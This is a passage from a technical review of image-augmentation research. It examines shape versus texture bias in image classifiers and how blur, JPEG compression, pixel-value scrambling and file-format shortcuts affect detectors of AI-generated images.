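| ViT-S, swapped textures | 76.4 | 44.4 | 32.4 | 42.2 |
| ViT-S, edges over patches | 80.6 | 44.7 | 34.7 | 41.5 |

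For ResNet-50, the mixtures improve every measure without lowering accuracy on unaltered photographs. The gains on renditions and sketches are 5 to 6 points, far below the 28 points on sketches in PACS. ImageNet-Sketch has a thousand categories instead of seven, and the mixtures look less like sketches than binary edge maps do. The mixtures are only about a point better than swapped textures on renditions and sketches, but much better on corrupted images. Computing an edge map and shuffling patches also takes less time than style transfer.

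The transformer's clean accuracy rose by 6 points, a surprisingly large gain compared with 0.7 points for ResNet-50. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because Tripathi and colleagues took transformers already trained on ImageNet and trained them for 20,000 more steps with the mixtures.

They also tested the networks on 160 edge maps and 160 silhouettes, which are filled in with black and so show an object's outer contour but no inner lines. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 35.6% on the edge maps but stayed at 54.4% on the silhouettes. This network therefore seems to have become better at using lines but not at recognising the overall outline. A larger network, ResNet-101, did improve on silhouettes, from 49.4% to 61.3%.

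### Does a preference for shape make networks robust?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed their networks' robustness to a reliance on shape, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily disturb textures while an object's shape stays relatively stable. Researchers therefore designed many later methods to increase shape preference, expecting this to improve robustness.

The numbers above do not fit this expectation well. Training on repainted pictures alone raised ResNet-50's shape preference from 22% to 81% but left its corruption error about the same. Training with edges over shuffled patches raised shape preference only from 20% to 24% but lowered the corruption error by 16.5. If shape preference determined robustness to corruption, training on repainted pictures should have lowered the corruption error far more than training with edges did.

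Tripathi and colleagues reply in part that the measure favours networks trained on repainted pictures, because its test pictures also come from style transfer. They prefer to measure the share of a network's features that encode shape, using pairs of pictures with the same shape. In ResNet-50, this share rose from 17.0% to 19.5% after the special training, and they report that it correlates strongly with robustness across networks. But those networks also differ in size and design. Before the special training, their largest transformer, ViT-L, had a slightly smaller share than the medium-sized ViT-B (21.6% against 21.9%) but a much lower corruption error (33.1 against 50.8).

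Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, tested the link more broadly. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories with each of 39 augmentations in turn, and measured its shape preference and accuracy on 17 altered versions of ImageNet pictures. Five of these versions change the style, for example to sketches or silhouettes, and the other twelve add noise, blur or similar damage.

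As shape preference rose, accuracy on the style changes usually rose too, while accuracy on the damaged pictures fell. The rise is partly built into the tests, because the pictures with conflicting cues used to measure shape preference are also one of the five style tests, so a network that names the shape more often scores higher on both. The fall on damaged pictures has no such explanation, and it contradicts the general claim that more shape preference means more robustness.

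Some of the most useful augmentations also have no obvious connection with texture. Shifting pictures sideways raised accuracy from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style changes, from 43.0% to 46.8% on the damaged pictures and from 89.1% to 92.2% on unaltered ones. Golpayegani and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet photographs usually having the object near the centre. Darkening the pictures gave the highest average accuracy under the 17 alterations, while a wavy distortion lowered that average by 3.5 points.

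Each of these augmentations doubled the number of training pictures, while the baseline network trained only on the originals. All the networks made the same number of passes over their training pictures, so the augmented ones trained for about twice as many steps, which could account for some of their gains over the baseline. This affects comparisons between augmentations less, because they all had the extra steps.

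Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and improve robustness directly instead of using shape preference as a target. Their results support this advice, but accuracy on drawings and repainted pictures tended to rise with shape preference, so the results do not show that shape is useless.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that pictures with conflicting cues measure what a network uses, as the dispute so far has assumed. First, the "texture" in those pictures also contains colours and pieces of outline, as in a chair texture made of many small chairs. Second, the texture also covers the background, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole picture receives more for texture than for shape. Third, the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have led them to look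 for shape. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is consistent with these doubts. When they filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white, the networks showed a weaker preference for texture.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. They used 50 pictures in each of 16 categories and tested 20 people on the same pictures, with written category names instead of icons. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. They suppressed shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts of an object.

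An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the texture was removed from the images, 83% with the 3-by-3 shuffle and only 28% with the 6-by-6 shuffle. People kept 76% of theirs with the 6-by-6 shuffle. These figures are the basis for Burgert and colleagues' conclusion about local shape, such as the form of a wheel or an ear.

The transformations differ in strength, however. By their measurements, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy under the shuffle. The shuffle also creates straight artificial edges about every 37 pixels, which the network has never seen. This unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop, since the ResNet-50 that Malik and colleagues trained on shuffled 20-pixel blocks lost only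 about a point. Their task was easier because it had only ten categories, but harder because the blocks were about half as wide.

Training also made a large difference. ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, including stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, kept 62% of its accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle, against 28% for the ordinary version. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%, while networks in the EfficientNet and MobileNet families still depended heavily on local shape. Networks trained on images together with text matched people most closely. The strong preference for texture in the 2018 experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how networks trained today behave.

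The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the 3-by-3 shuffle destroyed the overall shape, which supports the older claim that such networks make little use of whole outlines. The groups disagree about which local cues the networks use instead. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, and Burgert and colleagues would count much of what they called texture as local shape. Edge maps preserve short pieces of contour as well as whole outlines, so a network can get better at recognising sketches by using local contours alone. Shuffling large pieces of the sketches and measuring the drop in accuracy could test whether it also uses the whole outline.

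## Blur and JPEG compression in training detectors of generated images

Detectors of generated images depend largely on fine detail, whereas a network can often classify an object from its outline alone. Yet blur and JPEG compression, two of the most common augmentations for training these detectors, remove fine detail.

The effects of blur and JPEG augmentation on generalisation and on robustness to compression need separate measurements, because an augmentation can improve one and harm the other. A detector generalises if it recognises unaltered images from generators it wasn't trained on. It is robust to compression if it still works on compressed test images, whichever generator made them.

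### How upsampling leaves a trace

Generators that enlarge a small array into a picture do so in several steps, each of which typically doubles the width and height (upsampling) and then applies a learned filter. One way to double a row is to insert a zero after each value and let the filter fill the gaps. In a flat area of value 100, the row becomes 100, 0, 100, 0. A filter that adds half of each neighbour to the pixel gives 100 everywhere, but learned weights are seldom so exact. If the filter adds 0.49 of each neighbour, the row becomes 100, 98, 100, 98, a faint ripple that repeats every two pixels. Later upsampling stretches a ripple from an early step to a period of four, eight or more pixels.

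Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, looked for such regularities in images from 11 generators, all of which alternate upsampling and filtering. They subtracted a smoothed copy from each image, computed the frequency spectrum of the remainder, and averaged the spectra of up to 2,000 images per generator. The average spectra of most generated sets showed regular dots or lines, while those of real photographs looked much alike. ProGAN and BigGAN, two of the better generators, showed relatively few of these patterns, so a detector for them probably needs other cues.

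Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve of width σ. It multiplies the height of a ripple with a period of P pixels by

exp(−2π²σ²/P²)

The table gives the share of the ripple that survives.

| Period in pixels | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 29% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 73% | 29% | 6% |
| 16 | 93% | 73% | 50% |

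Blur removes the traces of the last upsampling step but leaves some of the traces of earlier steps. JPEG compression has a similar effect. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then quantises the strengths of these patterns instead of the pixel values, rounding each strength to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns and for lower quality settings, so a faint, fine ripple tends to round to zero. Compression also adds its own regularities, such as visible block edges.

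### One training generator and ten others

Wang and colleagues trained their detector using only one image generator, ProGAN, an early generative adversarial network (GAN). They chose a single generator because, in practice, nobody knows which generators' images a detector will later be used on. They used 20 ProGAN models, each trained on photographs of one category, such as cats or horses. The training set had 18,000 generated and 18,000 real images per category, for a total of 720,000. The detector was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

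The blur had a random σ between 0 and 3, and the JPEG compression had a random quality between 30 and 100. In the combined version, each training image had a 50% chance of being blurred and, independently, a 50% chance of being compressed. A milder version lowered both chances to 10%. The images used to test generalisation received neither augmentation.

The measure is average precision (AP). The detector ranks the test images from most to least likely to be generated. For each generated image, one computes the share of generated images among those ranked up to and including it, and AP is the average of these shares. If three generated images (G) and three real ones (R) come out in the order G, G, R, G, R, R, the shares are 1, 1 and ¾, and AP is 92%. Guessing gives about 50%. AP does not depend on the cut-off for labelling an image "generated", so a detector can have a high AP and still label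 most generated images "real".

The table gives AP in percent for each augmentation. The last row, calculated from the others, averages the ten test sets that are not from ProGAN.

| Test images | None | Blur | JPEG | Both, 50% | Both, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
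| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| StarGAN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.8 | 95.4 | 98.2 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| CRN | 93.5 | 66.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| IMLE | 90.3 | 66.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| SITD (brightens dark photographs) | 96.2 | 99.6 | 88.7 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| SAN (enlarges photographs) | 93.6 | 53.7 | 78.1 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepFake (replaces faces) | 98.2 | 95.1 | 88.1 | 66.3 | 89.0 |
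| Average without ProGAN | 89.1 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 | 91.9 |

With both operations at 50%, AP rises on six of the ten unseen generators, by as much as 31 points on GauGAN. It falls on the other four, by about 30 points on SAN and 32 on DeepFake, so the average rises by less than a point. The milder version raises the average by nearly 3 points and loses much less on DeepFake. On ProGAN itself, augmentation does not measurably lower AP.

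The variety of the training images affected mean average precision (AP) more than augmentation did. With blur and JPEG compression each applied with 50% probability, mean AP over all 11 test sets was 81.3% when training on two of the 20 categories and 91.4% when training on 16.

### Why losing fine detail can help or harm

Suppose that ProGAN's last upsampling step leaves a fine ripple that no other generator produces, while an earlier step leaves a coarser one that many generators share. In unaltered ProGAN images, the fine ripple may be the easier cue, and a network that learns only that cue will fail on other generators. Blur and compression remove the fine ripple from many training images, so the network also has to learn the coarser one. A network could in principle learn separate rules for altered and unaltered images, but varying the strength of the blur and compression at random makes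 this harder, because lightly altered photographs look like ordinary ones.

The results for blur alone show that this account is incomplete. Blur lowers AP on CRN and IMLE from above 90% to about 67%, whereas JPEG compression, which also removes fine detail, raises it to 99%. Compression adds its own patterns to both real and generated images, which may teach the network to ignore those patterns. It also weakens any shortcut based on file format. Frank and Holz (2021), who repeated the experiment in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, discussed the results with Wang's group and report that both groups found it hard to say exactly why augmentation helps.

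The loss on SAN is easier to explain. SAN enlarges real photographs, so their coarse structure comes from a camera and only the added fine detail comes from the network. Wang and colleagues point out that a detector that has learned to ignore such detail has no other evidence to use. They found no clear reason for the loss on DeepFake, whose images contain a generated face that a program has resized, blended into a real video frame and compressed. The average spectrum of these images shows no obvious trace of generation.

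In their replication, Frank and Holz first misread the combined augmentation and applied blur and compression together to the same half of the training images, leaving the other half unaltered. The original version decides independently whether to apply each one, which leaves only a quarter of the images unaltered, and the 10% version leaves 81%. Their AP on DeepFake rose with the unaltered share, from 73.0% with a quarter to 93.7% with half and 96.9% with 81%. Three runs with a quarter unaltered ranged only from 72.4% to 76.1%. The detector may therefore need enough unaltered training images to keep using the cue that reveals the replaced faces. AP on SAN did not rise steadily, at 74.1%, 72.3% and 82.2% for the same three shares.

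### How the gain depends on the training images

Frank and Holz reproduced the overall trend with ProGAN, but some of their numbers differed. After training with blur alone, AP on SAN was 83.9% in their experiment and 53.7% in the original. They used a different blur program, and the SAN test set has only 440 images. Results on SITD, which has 360 images, also varied from run to run.

They then generated a second training set with StyleGAN2, a later GAN, and compared it with ProGAN images of the same two categories, cats and horses. The table gives the average AP over the ten test generators that were not used to make either training set, calculated from their results for each generator.

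| Augmentation | Trained on ProGAN | Trained on StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 71.9 |
| Blur | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| JPEG | 86.3 | 70.2 |
| Both, 50% | 86.5 | 70.4 |
| Both, 10% | 87.3 | 70.4 |

Blur hurts the detector trained on ProGAN but improves the one trained on StyleGAN2 by more than 5 points, mostly through large gains on SITD and DeepFake. JPEG compression has smaller, nearly opposite effects. The choice of training generator matters more than any augmentation, with a gap of at least 6 points in every row. Frank and Holz suggest that ProGAN images have more in common with the test images because most of the test generators are about as old as ProGAN.

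The effect of augmentation also depended on the number of training categories. With two ProGAN categories, mean AP over all 11 test sets was 90.4% without augmentation and 84.3% with it. With eight categories, it was 92.1% without and 90.0% with. Augmentation helped only with 16 or more categories, and with all 20 it raised mean AP from 89.7% to 93.8%. These runs used the version that leaves half the images untouched, and most settings were run only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. The results still suggest that augmentation helps when the training images are varied.

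The effect of these augmentations also depends on the network. Frank and Holz trained VGG-11, an older and simpler convolutional network, on eight categories. Augmenting with JPEG compression raised its mean AP from 82.9% to 93.1%, and adding blur reduced this to 90.1%.

### Robustness to compression

To test robustness, Wang and colleagues also blurred or compressed the test images. Detectors trained without augmentation got worse on every test set. Training with both operations gave the best or nearly the best results in most cases, including on unseen generators. On SAN, however, the detector trained without augmentation remained the best. AP stayed at 100% on altered ProGAN images. Wang and colleagues infer from this that the traces are not confined to the finest detail.

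Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested robustness on a larger scale with AIGIBench, a benchmark they introduced in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* They retrained 11 detectors on 144,000 images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early diffusion model. The test images came from 23 generation methods, including recent diffusion models and face-swapping programs, and from two collections of generated pictures on social media and art sites. They then compressed the test images at JPEG quality 50. The table gives the percentages of generated and real images that six of the detectors labelled correctly before and after compression.

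| Detector | Generated: before, after | Real: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.9, 0.1 | 95.7, 100.0 |
| CNNDetection (Wang and colleagues) | 11.6, 17.2 | 98.2, 94.3 |
| CLIPDetection | 71.5, 33.0 | 73.3, 91.1 |
| FreqNet | 66.4, 1.4 | 65.9, 99.5 |
| AIDE | 67.0, 1.5 | 88.1, 98.9 |
| SAFE | 63.0, 0.0 | 96.8, 100.0 |

After compression, most detectors label almost every image "real", as expected if they rely on a trace that compression deletes. CNNDetection is the only one of the 11 that recognises more generated images after compression than before. The next best is CLIPDetection, which classifies features from CLIP, a network trained on images together with text. CLIPDetection follows the training protocol of Wang and colleagues, according to *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2025). AIGIBench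 kept each method's original settings, presumably including the JPEG augmentation used to train these two, which would explain why they withstand compression best.

In the same table, CNNDetection withstands compression but recognises only 11.6% of unaltered generated images, fewer than the plain ResNet-50 does. The two detectors may differ in more than augmentation, but Wang's recipe clearly does not generalise well to this newer collection. CNNDetection's robustness is also narrow. It recognised 2.6% of generated images with faint random noise, and 1.8% after the images had been halved in size and enlarged again.

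Resizing can do similar damage before detection starts. Many detectors shrink or enlarge each image to a fixed size, which averages neighbouring pixels much as blur does. When Li and colleagues cropped the test images instead, SAFE's overall accuracy rose from 64.9% to 79.9% and FreqNet's from 66.2% to 74.2%. Most of the improvement was on real images, however, and SAFE recognised slightly fewer generated images after cropping (63.0%) than after resizing (66.5%).

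### Other common augmentations on newer generators

AIGIBench also tested whether augmentation helps detectors generalise, using rotation, random colour changes (jitter) and masking, which hides part of the image. It did not vary blur or compression in this experiment. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, with equal numbers of real and generated test images. NPR analyses relations between neighbouring pixels that upsampling creates, while FreqNet and DFFreq analyse wave patterns in the image.

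| Detector | None | Rotation | Jitter | Masking | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDetection | 72.5 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 68.4 | 70.5 |
| FreqNet | 66.2 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 62.4 |
| NPR | 67.9 | 68.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 65.3 |
| DFFreq | 71.1 | 72.7 | 65.5 | 71.4 | 67.3 |
| SAFE | 79.5 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 78.7 | 79.9 |

No augmentation raises any detector's score by as much as 2 points, and jitter lowers one detector's score by more than 5. Li and colleagues conclude that common augmentations offer limited benefit and that the best choice depends on the detector.

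Some of the changes reflect a shift in the cut-off more than a change in how well the detector separates real from generated images. With jitter, FreqNet's accuracy on real images rose from 65.9% to 89.7%, while its accuracy on generated images fell from 66.4% to 36.8%. Its AP barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.2%. The network labelled more images as real but ranked them about as well as before. A different cut-off could restore much of the lost sensitivity but would cause more false alarms.

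### Searching for the best combination

In *Composite Data Augmentations for Synthetic Image Detection against Real-World Perturbations*, Amarantidou, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) searched for a better mixture. They trained a ResNet-50 on the ProGAN images of Wang and colleagues, choosing from about a dozen augmentations that included noise, sharpening, contrast changes and conversion to greyscale. Their greedy search trained one detector with each augmentation, kept the best augmentation, tried adding each of the others to it, and so on. This tests far fewer combinations than an exhaustive search would and can miss augmentations that help only together.

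The best set of augmentations was JPEG compression, blur and colour inversion, and using more than three brought no further gain. Wang and colleagues had used the first two. Changes to colour generally made little difference.

Amarantidou and colleagues report a gain of 22.53% in mean AP over training without augmentation. This is a relative figure, so a baseline of 75% would rise by 17 points to 92%. It also appears to average results on unaltered test images with results on blurred, noisy and compressed ones, so it mixes generalisation with robustness. The results for AutoAugment, a policy found by automatic search on object recognition, separate the two better. Detectors trained with it reached a mean AP of 96.15% on unaltered images, higher than any in the original experiment, but did worse on altered ones.

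Resizing was again the hardest test, lowering mean AP by 28 to 42%, mainly on test sets with large images. The researchers also tried a genetic algorithm, which represents each set of augmentations as a row of ones and zeros and recombines the most successful rows. It reached a mean AP of 71.53% in its hardest test, compared with 78.31% for the greedy search. But it evaluated only five sets in each of eight rounds and trained on four categories, so its lower score is weak evidence against the method.

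All the test images in this study came from GANs or other older generators. Amarantidou and colleagues note that diffusion models leave different traces, so another combination may work best for them. Konstantinidou and colleagues worked with newer images, including 10,000 real and generated ones from four social media platforms. They raised the average score of several detectors by 26.87%, but this figure reflects the combined effect of changes to the network, the training data, the cropping and the augmentation.

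### The 2026 challenge

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding recent comparison, a competition in which 511 participants registered and 20 teams submitted valid solutions. The organisers supplied 100,000 photographs and about 177,000 generated images from 20 open-source generators. To remove easy shortcuts, they based each generated image on a description of a real one and matched resolution and JPEG quality between the real and generated images.

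Each of the two test sets contained images from ten generators. None of these generators were in the official training set, though some were newer versions of ones that were. Half the test images, both real and generated, went through a chain of one to five random distortions. Some distortions, such as compression by a neural network and attacks on watermarks, were not among the 12 supplied for training.

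The organisers scored the two halves separately with ROC AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. The table shows the results of five of the nine leading teams on the hidden test set.

| Team | Distortions in training | Unaltered | Distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant International | Four levels, up to six per image | 0.997 | 0.971 |
| MICV | Single distortions and long chains | 0.997 | 0.971 |
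| TeleAI-TeleGuard | Distorted images paired with their originals | 0.981 | 0.929 |
| vincentlc | Up to three, applied to every image | 0.956 | 0.883 |
| Shallow Real | Official distortions | 0.995 | 0.837 |

Even the leading detectors rank a generated image below a real one about ten times as often when the images are distorted as when they are unaltered. Shallow Real comes close to the leaders on unaltered images but has the lowest score of the nine detectors on distorted ones. vincentlc's detector, which was trained only on distorted images, scores higher than Shallow Real on distorted images but lower on unaltered ones. Its developer attributes its robustness to the heavy augmentation. However, the two detectors also use different networks and training data, and Gushchin and colleagues report no experiment that removes only the augmentation from a detector.

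The leading teams also had advantages other than augmentation. Ant International combined two networks with seven billion weights each and found that larger networks and higher resolution consistently helped. MICV trained on millions of images, including some from commercial generators. One of these generators, Nano Banana Pro, was also used for the public test set, so MICV was tested partly on a generator it had trained on. Ant International generated extra training images with Z-Image, whose Turbo version was used for both test sets. The scores of these two teams are therefore better evidence of robustness to distortion than of generalisation to unseen generators.

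Robustness can be very high when the training set includes every generator used in the test. *A Multi-View and Confusion-Guided Ensemble Framework for Robust Synthetic Image Attribution* (Qu, 2026) describes an entry to another competition, in which the task was to identify which of ten generators had produced a face. All ten were in the training set. The organisers compressed, resized, blurred or otherwise altered the test images, but did not disclose how. Qu's combination of four networks scored 99.2%. Qu reports that compressing training images and converting some to grey made the system substantially more robust, but gives no figures for the system without these augmentations.

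## Scrambled pixel values in detectors of generated images

Blur and JPEG compression weaken the fine differences between pixels. In *Beyond Semantic Features*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scramble the pixel values instead, which amplifies tiny differences and makes the picture hard to recognise. The scrambling is a preprocessing step, applied to every image in training and at test. They argue that detectors otherwise learn flaws in the visible content, such as blurred areas and odd textures, which vary from one generator to the next. Hiding the content should leave the detector with the finer traces that many generators share.

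### The fixed mapping

The simpler of their two methods replaces each grey level v, from 0 to 255, by

φ(v) = v − 256 · round(v/256)

where "round" means rounding to two decimals. All images and all three colour channels get the same mapping.

| v | v/256 | Rounded | Times 256 | φ(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.5000 | 0.50 | 128.00 | 0.00 |
| 129 | 0.5039 | 0.50 | 128.00 | 1.00 |
| 130 | 0.5078 | 0.51 | 130.56 | −0.56 |
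| 131 | 0.5117 | 0.51 | 130.56 | 0.44 |

The outputs lie between −1.28 and 1.28, and consecutive grey levels always map to values either 1 or 1.56 apart. A difference of one grey level therefore covers 39% or 61% of the range, compared with 0.4% in an ordinary image. The faint ripple from the earlier example of an upsampling trace, 100, 98, 100, 98, becomes 0.16, 0.72, 0.16, 0.72, so its height grows from 0.8% of the range to 22%. Larger differences can shrink. For example, 128 and 151 become 0 and −0.04.

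The number of decimal places sets how strongly the pixel values are scrambled. With one decimal place, grey levels stay in order over stretches of about 25 levels, so much of the shading survives. With two decimal places, the order breaks every two or three levels.

It follows from the formula that the mapping keeps the lower six bits of each pixel and discards roughly the top two. Adding 64 to v raises both v/256 and its rounded value by 0.25, so the output stays the same. For example, the grey levels 192 to 195 give the same four outputs as 128 to 131. Within any run of 64 levels, all the outputs differ. The only exceptions to the repetition are 32, 96, 160 and 224, which fall exactly halfway between two rounded values. The software rounds two of them up and two down, so their outputs are 1.28 or −1.28.

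Quantisation to four equal bins does the reverse. After the fixed mapping, a dark surface at 60 and a bright one at 188 look identical, because both become 1.12. Most other edges are still visible, so the mapping hides a picture's content without removing all of it.

### The random mapping

The other method draws a new table for each channel of each image. The table assigns each of the 256 grey levels an independent random number between −1 and 1. Two photographs of the same scene would therefore get entirely different values.

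The mapping keeps flat areas flat but removes the size and direction of every difference between grey levels. The network is not given the table, so it cannot determine whether two different outputs came from neighbouring grey levels or from black and white. For example, the rows 100, 100, 101, 101 and 100, 100, 37, 37 are indistinguishable after the mapping. The network can learn only which pixels in the original channel had exactly the same grey level.

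### Accuracy on unseen generators

The main test uses GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs with images of the same thousand categories from eight generators. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset. They cropped images instead of resizing them, using random squares of 128 by 128 pixels for training and central squares for testing. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

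| Test generator | Plain ResNet-50 (%) | Fixed mapping (%) | Random mapping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (training generator) | 99.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Wukong | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| Midjourney | 54.9 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| GLIDE | 61.9 | 98.4 | 97.2 |
| VQDM | 56.6 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| ADM | 53.5 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| BigGAN | 52.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
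| Average | 72.1 | 98.4 | 97.5 |

The fixed mapping scores one point lower than the plain network on the training generator and more than 35 points higher on each of the five generators that the plain network fails on. The plain network's figures come from earlier publications and average 72.1%. A separate comparison in the same paper gives an average of 67.0% for the plain ResNet-50. The lower figure may come from a new run with cropped images, but the main text doesn't explain the difference. The average gain from the fixed mapping is 26 or 31 points, depending on the baseline.

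Zhou and colleagues also trained on ProGAN images of four categories and tested on images from nine other GANs. The fixed mapping reached 97.9% and the random mapping 96.9%, compared with 93.2% for the NPR detector, which analyses relations between neighbouring pixels. Both mappings did worst on S3GAN, where the fixed mapping reached 85.2% and the random mapping 77.4%.

### Does the gain come from hiding the content?

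The separate comparison covers other ways of hiding content, again with training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and testing on all eight generators. High-pass filtering removes gradual changes in brightness and keeps sharp ones. Patch shuffling is the grid shuffle described earlier, with smaller blocks.

| Preprocessing | Accuracy (%) | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| High-pass filtering | 64.4 | 70.2 |
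| Shuffling of 8-by-8-pixel patches | 70.7 | 80.6 |
| Shuffling of 2-by-2-pixel patches | 50.5 | 51.0 |
| Fixed mapping | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| Random mapping | 97.5 | 99.6 |

Zhou and colleagues measured how much content survives by training networks to recognise ImageNet objects in the altered pictures. Accuracy was lower with the mapping than with unaltered pictures or either kind of shuffling. They conclude that the mapping hides content best and that this is why detectors that use it generalise best.

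The detection results only partly fit this conclusion. Shuffling smaller patches hides more content but lowers the detector's accuracy to chance. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to excessive fragmentation. This is plausible because each pixel in a 2 by 2 patch keeps only one horizontal and one vertical neighbour, so any pattern that extends over more than two pixels is lost. Shuffling therefore changes the traces as well as the content. So does the mapping, which hides the content and also amplifies small differences up to 155 times relative to the range. Its gain could come from the amplification alone. Giving a network both the original and the mapped picture would provide it with the content and the amplified differences, and testing it on unseen generators would help to separate the two effects.

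Detectors are also unlikely to use the subject of a picture as a shortcut in GenImage, because its real and generated images cover the same categories. Content could still mislead a detector through a generator's typical blur or texture, as Zhou and colleagues suppose. However, the real and generated images in GenImage also differ in a way unrelated to content.

### File format as a shortcut

GenImage has the format difference described earlier. Its photographs are JPEG files, mostly with a quality of 96, and its generated images are PNG files. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, list six datasets for this task, and in each one all or most of the real images are JPEG-compressed while the generated ones are not. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, trace this kind of compression mismatch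 back to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that a dataset of manipulated photographs used different JPEG qualities for the manipulated and the untouched images.

Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors use this difference. They trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage and then compressed the generated test images. Accuracy fell strongly even at a quality of 95, because the detectors labelled more and more generated images "real". The drop might have occurred because compression destroyed the generator traces, so they also took a detector trained on the Midjourney part of GenImage and tested it on uncompressed photographs, which have no such traces.

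| Version of the photographs | Labelled "real" (%) |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.5 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0 |

Compression alone makes this detector more likely to label a photograph as real. It still labelled most uncompressed photographs correctly, so format was one of several cues.

Image size was another bias. Each generator in GenImage produces squares of one fixed size, while the photographs vary. Many detectors resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on how much the image was resized. After correcting for compression, Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors did worse on photographs close in size to the generated training images. This could help explain why the plain network succeeds only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, which all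 produce images of 512 by 512 pixels. The other five generators use different sizes. Removing both biases from the data raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50 across generators by more than 11 points.

Cropping avoids the marks of resizing but leaves those of compression, which the mapping could amplify. With the quantisation table that JPEG software commonly uses, a quality of 96 rounds the strength of the finest wave pattern to a multiple of 8. By calculation, this deletes the pattern if it changes pixels by less than about one grey level. The fixed mapping enlarges a difference of one grey level to 39% or 61% of the range. Compression also changes how often neighbouring pixels have exactly the same value, and the random mapping keeps this information.

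The fixed mapping's accuracy varies little across eight quite different generators, from 96.8% to 98.9%. A cue shared by all eight would produce this pattern. Either upsampling or the missing compression could leave such a cue.

Some of the evidence supports a genuine trace. Zhou and colleagues applied the mapping to smooth areas of Midjourney images and of photographs from RAISE, a collection of raw camera images. The generated areas showed a checkerboard of noise, and the photographs showed smooth transitions. JPEG compression is unlikely to explain this difference, but these are only a few examples and do not measure a detector's performance. The GAN experiment is also less exposed to the shortcut. Most of its training photographs were originally JPEG files, but Wang and colleagues had resized them to 256 by 256 pixels and saved them as PNG, which blurs the marks of compression.

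In their main text, Zhou and colleagues report no test on recompressed images or on real and generated images with matched formats. The 98.4% therefore does not show how much of the gain would remain if the formats were the same.

### SAFE, a detector that keeps the pixel values in order

SAFE, which did well in AIGIBench on unaltered images but failed after compression, shows why such a test matters. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Synthetic Image Detection Towards Generalization*, built it from ordinary operations, some of which are augmentation and some preprocessing:

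1. Cut out a square of 256 by 256 pixels instead of resizing the image. The position is random in training and central at test.
2. In training, change brightness, contrast and saturation by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5.
3. In training, rotate the image by a random angle of up to 180 degrees in either direction.
4. In half of the training images, black out randomly placed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, covering up to 75% of the picture.
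5. In training and at test, keep only the finest diagonal detail, which a wavelet transform separates from the rest.

Upsampling and filtering make neighbouring pixels more alike in generated images than in photographs. Resizing weakens this difference, so the images are cropped instead. The colour changes and rotations make colour and subject less useful as cues, and masking forces the network to judge from small areas.

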